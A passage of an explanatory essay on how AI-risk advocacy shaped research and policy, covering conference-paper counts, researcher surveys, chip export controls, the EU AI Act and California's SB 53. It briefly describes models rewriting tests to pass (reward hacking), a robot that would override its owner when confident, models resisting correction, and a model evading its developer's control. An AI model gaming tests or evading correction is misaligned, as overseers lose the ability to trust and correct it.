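Some of the paper's terms are now so common that people use them without knowing where they came from. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind, still uses the paper's cleaning robot example to explain safety.

A recent count of conference papers gives a rough idea of which problems became research areas. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) sorts safety papers from 2020 to 2025 into 19 topics adapted from published research agendas. The topics include scalable oversight but not side effects or safe exploration.

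| Term | Before 2016 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Philosophers discussed a narrower version, "wireheading" | Everyday word for models that cheat at a task |
| Scalable oversight | People knew the difficulty, but had no common name for it | A standard branch of alignment research, with 113 papers in Silva's count |
| Distributional shift | Ordinary term in machine learning | Still ordinary, and not specific to safety |
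| Safe exploration | Established topic in robotics and reinforcement learning | Still mainly a topic there |
| Negative side effects | A few informal discussions | Seldom a research area of its own |

Engineers adopted the term "reward hacking" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) because they needed a name for something their models were doing. Developers now train language models by trial and error on programming tasks, and a model that has to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead. Side effects got plenty of attention while researchers worked with simulated robots. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for example, proposed rewarding an agent for keeping other tasks possible. Interest faded when the field turned to chatbots, which have no physical surroundings to disturb, though it may return now that AI agents act on real computers.

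The paper gave the field some of its terms, but researchers kept the ones that described what they were seeing. "Reward hacking" would probably be as obscure today as "wireheading" if models had never learned to exploit flaws in how they were rewarded.

### What the 2015 grants and Russell's centre produced

Nobody has published a full account of what the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants produced, though Open Philanthropy has published guesses about which projects had needed the money. A few results are easy to trace. Katja Grace, whose forecasting project won one of the smallest grants, ran the first large survey of AI researchers the following year. Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which included a student who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", worked on making systems that withstand bad data. Of the three projects, Russell's at Berkeley produced the best-known theoretical idea, cooperative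 inverse reinforcement learning.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what someone wants from what they do. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot share a reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it.

Suppose a robot finds papers on an office floor. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are rubbish. Throwing out rubbish is worth 10 points, and throwing out papers that their owner needs costs 20. If the robot bins them immediately, it can expect

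0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

If the robot announces its plan and waits, the owner will stop it whenever she needs the papers. It then avoids the loss, and its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, which is higher than if it didn't let her interfere.

The robot also learns from her. Say she picks up one sheet and files it, which she would do nine times in ten if she needed the papers and one time in ten if she didn't. The robot's estimate of the chance that the papers are rubbish drops from 80 percent to about 31 percent. Because she shares the robot's reward, she has a reason to teach it by filing the sheet slowly and visibly. The robot might learn less from an ordinary demonstration, in which she just does the job as well as she can.

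The weak point is that a robot gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain, or if it thinks the owner makes too many mistakes. With these figures, it would score higher by ignoring her if it expected her to make the wrong decision more than a third of the time. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider dispute between people who want a machine to learn human values and people who want to be sure they can correct it. A machine that had learned those values perfectly would hardly need correcting, but nobody knows how to tell when it has.

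The idea predates the centre, since "Concrete Problems" cited it in June 2016, two months before Russell launched the centre. The centre's researchers developed it further. In 2017 they published inverse reward design, a method in which a robot treats the reward its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definitive statement of it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* cites it as a method that avoids side effects to some degree and as proof that practical progress is possible.

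Even so, the labs did not build their chatbots this way. Amodei and colleagues had warned that practical systems were a long way off, since a robot would need a rich model of the people around it. Although Russell's centre supplied the clearest argument for doing something else, the companies used RLHF, an easier method that normally trains a model against a single estimate of people's wishes, as though that estimate were right.

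The centre's students may have mattered more than its theory. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the 2016 paper, became a professor at MIT, and Jaime Fisac became one at Princeton. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind's safety team, and Adam Gleave founded FAR AI. Talented Berkeley students would mostly have found good jobs in AI anyway, and no public study compares the centre's graduates with the others. But the centre clearly changed what some of them worked on. Shah, for example, had been studying how to get computers to write programs before he switched to safety.

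In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they still knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. They listed 29 research directions that might bear on it. One explanation they gave for the gap was that work relevant to human extinction usually helps with smaller problems too, so researchers explain their work in terms of those. Another was that science fiction had made the subject embarrassing.

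Their claim depends heavily on the words "at length", since one of the agendas they review has "superintelligence" in its title. But the pattern they describe is plausible. Six years after Bostrom's book, researchers had taken up problems that the advocates cared about and were justifying the work on other grounds. This makes the influence of advocacy hard to see in the published record, and anyone who assumes that every safety paper has a hidden motive could easily exaggerate it.

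### MIRI's mathematics

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did little to adapt its work to what machine-learning researchers were doing. Its researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should behave, an agenda later known as agent foundations. For example, they studied how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

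According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares of MIRI said in 2015 that the institute looked for problems nobody could solve even if the real challenge were much simpler. In 2018 Yudkowsky warned readers, through a character in a dialogue, not to expect this research to lead directly to applications. A student who wanted to publish an experiment by the next conference deadline had little reason to work on it.

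Few conference papers were about agent foundations. Silva counted 37 over six years, out of more than 69,000 papers of all kinds. The yearly number barely changed, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the total number of safety papers, only 34 in 2020, grew much faster.

Counts of conference papers understate this work, because MIRI published much of it on forums and from 2018 kept most of its new research private. Popularity is also a poor test of whether the mathematics is right. Ngo hopes that a better understanding of intelligence will eventually help people align ordinary neural networks, which MIRI's critics and supporters both tended to overlook. But MIRI's way of framing the problem hardly spread among researchers, even though it had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone and had recruited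 some very able people. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used a cleaning robot as its main example, spread much more widely.

### The textbook

Russell had an influence no other advocate had, because he and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for decades the standard introduction to the subject. Earlier editions taught students that an intelligent machine acts to achieve the objective it has been given. The fourth edition, published in 2020, calls this the "standard model" and rejects it in the first chapter, in favour of machines that are uncertain about what people want, which Russell had proposed in *Human Compatible*.

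The new edition also covers the mathematics of a machine that lets people switch it off, and of games in which a machine helps someone whose preferences it doesn't know. But most of the book still explains how to search, plan and learn with a fixed objective, because most of the methods work that way. Students can learn nearly all of these methods without returning to the ideas in the first chapter.

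According to the book's website, more than 1,500 universities have used it. That figure covers all its editions and doesn't show how many courses adopted the new one or which chapters they assign. Nobody seems to have measured an effect on teaching, though it would not be very difficult. Someone could collect syllabuses and exam papers from before and after 2020, count how many mention uncertain objectives, and compare them with courses that use other books. For now, the textbook is good evidence that Russell changed what he taught, but only suggestive evidence that others did.

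The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 2009, already discussed the risk of an intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, so the campaign of 2014–2020 did not introduce the subject to the book. That discussion came near the end, in a chapter that lecturers could skip. The 2020 edition made the problem part of its definition of the field, which required a co-author who had become convinced of the problem.

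### What researchers said when someone asked

Surveys are the best evidence of when opinion changed. Grace's project, AI Impacts, has asked AI researchers several times how much more or less society should prioritise safety research than it does now. Another team, which included some of the same people, asked a similar question in 2019.

| Survey | Who received it | Answers | Response rate | Want more priority for safety |
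|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six publication venues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

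Taken at face value, the table rules out ChatGPT as the cause. The 2022 survey closed before ChatGPT came out, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the share wanting more safety research had hardly moved by the autumn of 2023, after a year of excitement and two famous open letters. The table also seems to rule out GPT-3, because nearly all the change had happened by October 2019, seven months before OpenAI published it.

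The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the 2019 team changed the definition of safety research. In 2016 it meant work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at making AI more capable, and the examples included long-term existential risk. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which almost any engineer would favour. The surveyors cautioned that the wording might explain the rise.

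There is some evidence that small changes in wording don't matter much. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave one group the old definition and another the same definition with an added example about bias, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. But the 2019 definition changed more than one example. Without the 2019 survey, we can tell that opinion rose by about 22 points between 2016 and 2022, but not how much of the rise came before GPT-3.

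The survey question also measures priority relative to the present, and the amount of safety research grew a great deal between 2016 and 2023. A researcher who answered "more" in every survey wanted a larger total each time, so unchanged results could hide a real change in opinion.

ChatGPT's effect is clearer in the forecasts. It changed researchers' minds about when powerful AI would arrive much more than about whether it was dangerous. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the next survey it jumped to 2047. The share who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell in the same survey from 48 to 38 percent.

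AI Impacts offers reasonable evidence that worried researchers weren't simply more likely to answer its 2023 survey. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and only about 10 percent said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Researchers who had thought about the subject little or not at all gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts belongs to the advocates' circle and has reason to defend its work, but these checks are better than most surveys attempt. They can't rule out that the 85 percent who didn't answer cared less.

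Researchers can want more safety research without accepting the advocates' argument, and the advocates seem to have won sympathy for their subject more easily than agreement that it is urgent. In 2019 researchers rated bias in criminal justice, unsafe self-driving cars and mass surveillance among the most important problems of the next ten years, and gave significantly less weight than the American public to making AI systems' goals match human values. In 2023, 54 percent of those surveyed called Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, which was also the majority view in 2016.

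### How big the field is now

The answer depends on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, wrote its own definition because, it says, no authoritative one exists. Its definition is very broad and includes security and many related concerns. Using that definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 safety articles were published between 2018 and 2023. The annual number rose by 312 percent over that period, but AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, so safety still made up only about 2 percent of the total.

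Newer figures from ETO cover 2019 to 2024 and imply a total of about 56,000 articles. American output grew by 66 percent in that time, and Chinese output by 365 percent. The ten companies with the most articles include IBM, Amazon and the German manufacturer Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish much of their safety work on their own websites. Advocacy can't plausibly explain most of a field with these contributors, since a company like Bosch needs reliable machines regardless of warnings about AI risk.

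Silva used a definition much closer to the advocates' concerns, limited to research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. General work on reliability went into another category. Among papers accepted at ten leading conferences, the numbers were:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
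| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The steepest rise in safety papers came after ChatGPT. If opinion had already shifted by 2019 or 2022, the shift took years to affect what people published, and did so only once there were powerful models to study and companies hiring people to study them. Some of this delay follows from the definition of a safety paper, because it is difficult to write about securing a highly capable system before such systems exist. The papers were also sorted by a language model that saw only titles and abstracts, and a second model often disagreed about which ones were centrally about safety. Neither problem is likely to explain a 38-fold increase.

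Estimates of staff numbers and funding are rougher. In a 2025 post on LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related subjects such as policy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. He included only organisations or teams devoted to safety, so an academic who wrote one paper on the subject would not be counted. The best-documented funding figure is still Open Philanthropy's $336 million. The labs don't publish what they spend on safety.

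Silva made the count to criticise the field for ignoring harm to Black people, but it also showed a gap that should trouble the advocates. Only 28 safety papers in six years, or 1.3 percent, studied scheming, control of models that might resist, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and training methods accounted for 72 percent. Similarly, in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broader review, the rarest of eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which includes machines resisting correction or altering their own code.

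The labs publish many of their studies of scheming and dangerous abilities outside conferences, so conference papers again leave out some of this work. But at universities, which the advocates tried to reach from the start, the subject has grown most where it overlaps with making products work.

Some of the early advocates are still trying to change what researchers study. Russell and Tegmark sit on the 14-member steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, alongside Bengio and several leading Chinese scientists. Government representatives and researchers from universities and AI companies commented on the drafts. A similar list of research topics in 2015 had required a closed conference in Puerto Rico and a very mild letter.

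## Did advocacy change laws and government policy?

Until 2020, AI-risk advocates sometimes got governments to mention their worries, but hardly ever to act on them. Most of the action came after ChatGPT was released, and some of the officials and advisers behind it had worked at research centres that the advocates had founded or funded. Governments published their views in the early period, so the advocates' influence then is fairly easy to judge. Their later influence is harder to judge, because excitement over ChatGPT, rivalry with China and ordinary lobbying would have produced some AI policy even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

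### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held four workshops on AI and asked the public for comments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Etzioni opened the series by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of the written comments sent to the White House. Bostrom's institute suggested four research topics, including how to keep a machine from resisting interruption. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding what AI was. A respondent from Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The AAAI said that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's account of superintelligence and that false fears should not hold back research. But it also asked the government to fund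 a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

The White House published its conclusions that October. Officials described the intelligence explosion and the possibility of human extinction, then wrote that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund some research on the longer term.

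This argument depends on the officials' belief that AGI was at least decades away. A government that thought AGI might be only ten or fifteen years away would have had reason to find out who was training the largest models. The United States did not try to do this until 2023.

MIRI still called the US government's report very promising. It came only two years after *Superintelligence*, and it set out the book's main worry without ridicule, discussed the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited one of MIRI's own papers. President Obama told *Wired* that people in his position had all spoken to "folks like Elon Musk", and that it would be prudent to look for signs of general intelligence on the horizon. A federal research plan published the same day as the report also covered long-term safety. But Donald Trump won the presidency the next month, and his 2019 order on AI focused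 on American leadership and did not mention superintelligence.

### California endorses the Asilomar Principles

The advocates' most complete success on paper was a California resolution supporting all 23 Asilomar Principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced it in April 2018. The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. It passed the Senate on 30 August, and nobody in either chamber voted against it.

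By endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles, California's legislature agreed that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and that self-improving AI needs strict controls. Probably few members had thought about either. Kiley told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. He also said the resolution would reinforce California's competitive edge. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the vote historic but concedes that the principles create no enforceable policy.

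In 2023 another Assembly member introduced a nearly identical resolution, after the release of ChatGPT and a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis, says the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat", although the analysis's previous page includes principle 21, on "catastrophic or existential risks". The analysis lists no organisation in support or opposition, not even the Future of Life Institute. The Assembly approved the resolution 74 to 0. The last action recorded in the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) is the resolution's referral to a Senate committee nine days later.

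California's 2018 resolution passed unanimously, but it was nonbinding and required nothing of anyone, so the vote is poor evidence that advocacy influenced policy. When California passed a binding law on advanced AI in 2025, its legislators cited a new expert report rather than the 2018 resolution.

### What Brussels took out

In Europe, the advocates came closer to influencing a document with consequences. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, including Tallinn, to write ethics guidelines for AI. That December the group, called the AI HLEG, published a draft with a section on "potential longer-term concerns", which named conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that such an AGI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.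 The experts wrote that these scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful, so it was worth spending money to reduce the uncertainty. They also admitted that they had not agreed on any of this.

The final guidelines of April 2019 reduced the section to a footnote, which stated that some of the experts believed in such risks and many others considered them unrealistic.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, made the disagreement public. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that he and Urs Bergmann of the fashion retailer Zalando were responsible for listing what nobody should do with AI in Europe. They chose scoring citizens, identifying people by their faces, AI that hides what it is, and research on autonomous weapons. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". In slides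 for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) wrote, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." Companies and their lobbying associations held 26 of the group's 52 seats, and ethics experts held four.

Metzinger's account suggests that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, rather than industry, got the section on long-term risks removed. They had threatened to leave the group if it stayed. Floridi objected even though the draft took its ethical principles from a paper he had written with colleagues, which compared six earlier lists, including Asilomar's. He had evidently found the Asilomar Principles useful without wanting their claims about superintelligence. Klöver and Fanta do not give his or Dignum's side. Metzinger thought the long-term scenarios very unlikely but said that people should not ignore them.

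In the post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with some of the writing, shares Metzinger's disappointment. He quotes Metzinger, who called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but still the best in the world.

The deletion probably made little difference. The guidelines were not binding, and although Belfield notes that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated she would base regulation on the group's work, two of its ethicists soon felt ignored. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports their complaint that the Commission had not listened to its own experts in its 2020 White Paper. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27* cites the guidelines as a source of seven non-binding principles, which companies may use in voluntary codes.

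The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, restored much of what Metzinger had lost. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It exempts military AI, so his red line on weapons is still missing, but it does include the long-term risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, whereas the final law has a chapter on them, and one recital mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control. Ethicists had considered including such risks unrealistic in 2019, but European politicians accepted it after ChatGPT came out.

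### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, is a useful test of what researchers' warnings can achieve. It had a specific demand, a formal forum for making it and far more public support than any campaign about superintelligence. Some of the same people took part in both, but autonomous weapons were a much nearer danger than superintelligence.

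The Future of Life Institute released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a large AI conference on 28 July 2015. The letter described autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades" and called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. An early list from Stop Killer Robots (2015), the main campaign group, included 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among 20,171 signers. The institute's page now shows 34,378 signatures.

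The letter cannot have started the diplomatic process. Campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots in early 2013, and governments agreed that year to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on inhumane weapons. The letter may have helped to advance the process. At the end of 2016, governments agreed to replace their informal meetings with a formal group of experts, and researchers sent a second letter when that change took effect.

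In 2020 Belfield thought the prospects of the campaign against autonomous weapons looked much like those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. That comparison now looks too hopeful. Each of those earlier campaigns won a treaty about five years after it began, and in both cases sympathetic governments left the convention to negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have spent more than 13 years on a process that any one country can block.

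At the convention's review conference in November 2026, for example, a clear majority of governments backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter that favours a treaty, reports that by about two in the morning on the last night, the majority had given up the word "protocol", which would have made the result binding, and offered to "negotiate" an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, delegates were left with a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

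A group of experts will work on the text on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered the technology. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, but Tegmark called it "an empty agreement".

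Support for a treaty is wide but a little softer than the campaign suggests. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 governments as supporters in the title of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. Thousands of researchers and most of the governments taking part could not overcome two military powers that did not want to limit their options.

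### From a Georgetown think tank to chip controls

The limits on selling AI chips to China, by contrast, came about without an open letter supporting them and with little public debate. They took effect within four years of the founding of the think tank that did most of the preparatory work.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. That was about eight times the total of all 37 grants from the 2015 competition. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's institute, published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, and run the US intelligence services' research agency. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy to be its director of strategy. *What just happened?* mentions the work of another early employee, Remco Zwetsloot, on visas for AI researchers.

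CSET's researchers studied where advanced chips came from. In a 2020 paper, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, who had also worked at Bostrom's institute, argued that democracies should restrict exports of the machines that make these chips, so that China would keep relying on imported chips. Only a few companies, in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, could build those machines.

Several of the centre's people then joined the Biden administration. Matheny took a senior technology post at the White House in 2021 but left for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, before the chip export controls came out. Tarun Chhabra ran the National Security Council's work on technology, and Khan joined his staff. The Commerce Department issued the controls on 7 October 2022, restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips.

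ChatGPT could not have prompted the October 2022 chip export controls, because OpenAI released it almost eight weeks later. Rivalry with China is a much more likely cause. The Obama administration had stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputers in 2015. Under Trump, the United States cut off Huawei, restricted China's largest chipmaker and persuaded the Dutch government not to let the most advanced chipmaking machines go to China. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, but Matheny was a member, so its recommendation was not wholly independent of him.

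Without CSET, Washington would probably still have tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment within a year or two. Restricting AI chips for a whole country was a more unusual idea, and officials might not have arrived at it until ChatGPT showed what the chips could do. CSET mapped the industry and supplied people who understood it well enough to write a rule. No public record shows who chose the thresholds.

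It is less clear that any of this was an effect of warnings about AI. CSET's papers on chips were mainly about national security and the advantages of democracies. The advocates' money and former colleagues helped produce the policy, but officials adopted it to stay ahead of China. In a speech three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

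### Did the controls slow the race or harden it?

The controls seem to have held Chinese labs back somewhat. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. But the first version of the controls covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with one another. Data exchange was included because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling to China for another year. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on chips modified this way.

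The chip controls have set Chinese models back less than a shortage of chips might suggest. Suppose the controls left Chinese labs with a tenth of the computing power of American ones. If the computing power used for leading models grows fivefold a year, the Chinese labs should be about 17 months behind (log 10 / log 5 years). By late 2026 their best models were only a few months behind the best ones on sale in America. Either the shortage was milder than assumed here, because of stockpiles, smuggling and the gap in the rules, or Chinese researchers made up for it with better methods and by learning from American models.

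A lead over China would make AI safer only if American labs used it to be careful. They have mostly been racing one another, and export controls on China don't slow OpenAI or Google. The controls might even encourage American labs to hurry, since a lead that depends on them may not last. Amodei argues that the controls could give democracies time to deal with the risks. Like the argument for having a careful lab in the lead, his is weak because the leader may not use that time to be careful.

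There is also evidence that the controls hardened the rivalry. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in 2024 it set up a fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry. But China had created its first such fund in 2014, so it wanted its own chips long before the controls. It also signed a declaration on AI safety at Britain's summit a year after the controls began, which suggests that cooperation was still possible.

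The US government has since treated the export controls as something it can trade away. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip than previously allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Officials who saw the controls mainly as protection against a catastrophe would probably not have sold exemptions. The controls slowed Chinese developers, but there is little sign that they slowed the race as a whole, and they probably gave both governments another reason to see AI as a contest.

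### Britain's route from research centres to an institute

British advocates were unusually close to government, since Oxford and Cambridge both had research centres on existential risk and many civil servants had studied at one of them. Belfield notes that the AI community proposed and campaigned for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2017.

The best evidence of the advocates' influence is a sentence in the UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021 stating that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It was published 14 months before ChatGPT's release, competition with China gave ministers no reason to write it, and it is hard to think of a company that would have lobbied for it. The vocabulary is also plainly that of people who had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But the rest of the strategy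 was mostly about investment, skills and growth, and the sentence committed the government to very little.

Advocacy mattered more in 2023, when British ministers suddenly needed a policy. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. In June he announced a summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead a new team with £100 million to spend. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay that April calling for the world to slow down the race to "God-like AI". At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that powerful AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

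Hogarth's team became the AI Safety Institute, which tests the labs' models for dangerous abilities. Geoffrey Irving joined as a research director. Jade Leung, who had helped build the AI governance group at Bostrom's institute before going to OpenAI, took another senior post. The United States announced its own institute during the summit and later put Christiano in charge of safety there.

The G7's response to ChatGPT gives some idea of what governments would have done without AI-risk advocates. Its leaders met in Hiroshima four days before Sunak's meeting and began a joint process on AI. Their topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation, but not loss of control. Without the advocates, Britain would probably have done something similar, and it would have had far fewer people ready to test a model. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role after Brexit, so a summit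 of some kind was likely anyway.

Britain's AI Safety Institute has lasted better than the international summits' focus on safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 was largely about investment. That same week, the British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security, but kept its staff and testing.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No lab paused, but the letter had more effect on politicians. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarming statements but shared its main concern. They promised rules for very powerful AI and called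 for an international summit. Their statement is the clearest link between a warning and the act's chapter on general-purpose models, though the Parliament would surely have had to deal with ChatGPT somehow even without the letter.

The second statement was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy. It called for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI as high a priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it in her annual speech that September, and California's legislative staff quoted it in their analysis of the second Asilomar resolution.

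ChatGPT made people listen to these warnings, and most of what they heard came from the earlier campaign. The institute behind the first letter was founded in 2014, and several of the most prominent signatories had signed the mild letter of 2015. For example, in the US Senate on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman the warning about superhuman machine intelligence from Altman's own 2015 blog post. Blumenthal did not quite take the warning at face value, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

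Other governments responded to ChatGPT without help from the advocates. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of March over OpenAI's handling of personal information. China published draft rules in April, largely about what chatbots may say. On their own, governments seem to have applied their existing worries to the new technology. The advocates added the idea that a model might be dangerous because of what it could do.

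That idea first had legal force in the United States through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times the estimated amount used for GPT-4. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, but state legislators had already borrowed its threshold.

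### The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

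SB 53, a state law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Each company decides what its framework contains. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of Bostrom's central fear that a court could apply: a model that evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage.

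New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In both states, advocates put AI risk on the agenda, and companies were a large part of the reason the final law forbids so little.

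The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is less closely connected to the early advocates. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary. Although the accord's name recalls Bostrom, an order issued the day it was signed told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the term no longer refers specifically to the kind he feared.

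The table sets out where the main provisions came from, as far as the record shows.

| Provision | Where it appears | Documented source | Link to advocacy before 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | SB 53, RAISE Act | The labs' own policies, from 2023 | Strong, through the people who wrote them |
| Loss of control as a catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Debate over Wiener's vetoed bill | Strong for the idea, none known for the wording |
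| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | SB 53 | Biden's order of 2023 | Indirect, through advisers |
| Incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act | Long-standing practice in aviation and computer security | Not needed |
| Outside auditors | White House Accord | Financial auditing, and the labs' agreements with evaluators | Partial, through METR's founder |

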